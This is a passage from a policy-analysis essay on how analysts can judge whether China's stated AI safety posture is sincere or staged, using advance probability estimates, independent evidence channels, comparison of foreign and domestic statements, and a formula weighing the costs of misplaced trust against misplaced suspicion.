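An analyst might write down in December 2026 that, by the end of 2027, China will publish a draft mandatory standard requiring tests for biological misuse or self-copying. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.6 if Beijing is serious about AI safety and 0.2 if it isn't. If the analyst starts with a 0.4 probability that Beijing is serious, that probability would rise to about 0.67 if the draft appeared and fall to 0.25 if it didn't. The numbers are guesses, but colleagues can challenge them in advance, and the analyst can't later claim that the missing standard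 must be secret without admitting to a change of mind.

Analysts can also choose evidence that no single actor controls. Heuer noted that deceivers try to control as many channels as possible, because people trust a small amount of consistent information more than a larger amount that is less consistent. A ministry's framework and the state newspaper articles praising it count as one channel. Tests of downloaded models, complaints from competing companies and accounts by former employees would be much harder for one organisation to align. These sources will sometimes disagree, and the analyst should not force them to agree.

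More channels of information are not enough, because Heuer's research suggested that targets of deception often receive accurate information and explain it away. This is another reason for analysts to write down in advance what would contradict the explanation they favour.

A third safeguard is to compare what Chinese officials tell foreigners with what they tell each other in Chinese. The comparison works best when the speaker, subject and month are the same, because a difference in wording is then more likely to come from the difference in audience. If officials warned foreigners about runaway AI but never mentioned it to Chinese companies, it would be more likely that the warnings were staged. The record so far is mixed. The party's Third Plenum decision, written for its own officials, placed AI safety alongside biosecurity, which is hard to explain as a show for foreigners. But the standards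 that companies must follow put political content first.

Differences between what Chinese officials tell foreign and domestic audiences don't prove deception. American officials also speak differently to allies and to voters, and a diplomat may leave out details that foreigners wouldn't understand. The Chinese version isn't always the honest one, either. Chinese officials know that foreign analysts read Chinese, and propagandists have reasons to exaggerate to a domestic audience. The most useful domestic texts are still orders that are expensive for companies to obey.

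### Does a public list help the deceiver?

Anyone who publishes a list of trusted indicators also tells a deceiver what to fake, much as India learned from American satellite images what to hide. This objection is strong for indicators that are easy to produce. If American officials announced that they trusted frameworks with numerical risk thresholds, more Chinese companies would probably add numbers to their frameworks.

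The case for keeping the list of indicators secret is weaker for costly indicators. To fake withholding a finished flagship model, a company would have to actually withhold it and lose the sales. Sincere developers also need to know what would persuade outsiders, just as Spence's able applicants need to know how much education employers reward. Secrecy would deny them that knowledge and stop other researchers from pointing out bad indicators.

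Some things should stay private, such as the exact questions in a safety test or the small inconsistencies that made an analyst doubt a document. An evaluator can also choose at short notice which models to test, so that a developer cannot prepare one for inspection and neglect the rest.

### The cost of each error

How much evidence an official should demand depends on what the official wants to do with it. Let L be the loss from trusting a posture that turns out to be staged, and M the loss from dismissing one that turns out to be real. If p is the probability that the posture is real, trusting it is the better bet when

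p > L / (L + M).

Lifting chip controls could do great harm if China's posture were staged, because the United States can't take back chips it has already sold. If L is 9 and M is 3, officials should want p above 0.75. A joint exercise to practise reporting AI accidents risks much less. If L is 1 and M is 4, p needs to be only 0.2. An analyst who puts p at 0.4 could therefore support the exercise and oppose lifting the controls without contradiction. These values are invented, and officials will disagree about the real ones, but the formula at least separates disagreements about China from disagreements about the stakes.

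Verification lowers L because it lets the United States discover a deception sooner and withdraw. Small steps can also lower L if each one produces new evidence before the next. The harm from dismissing a real posture is easier to overlook. Besides prolonging the race, it could cause Chinese scientists who had argued for restraint to lose their influence if their government got nothing in return.

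The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to discover them. If Washington trusted a staged posture, a defector or a dangerous model might eventually expose the deception, as Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat. If Washington dismissed a real one, any slowdown that might have followed would never happen, so nobody could later cite it as evidence of the mistake. Officials are therefore more likely to learn from being fooled than from being too suspicious. The United States found out how wrong it had been about Iraq only after invading and searching the country.
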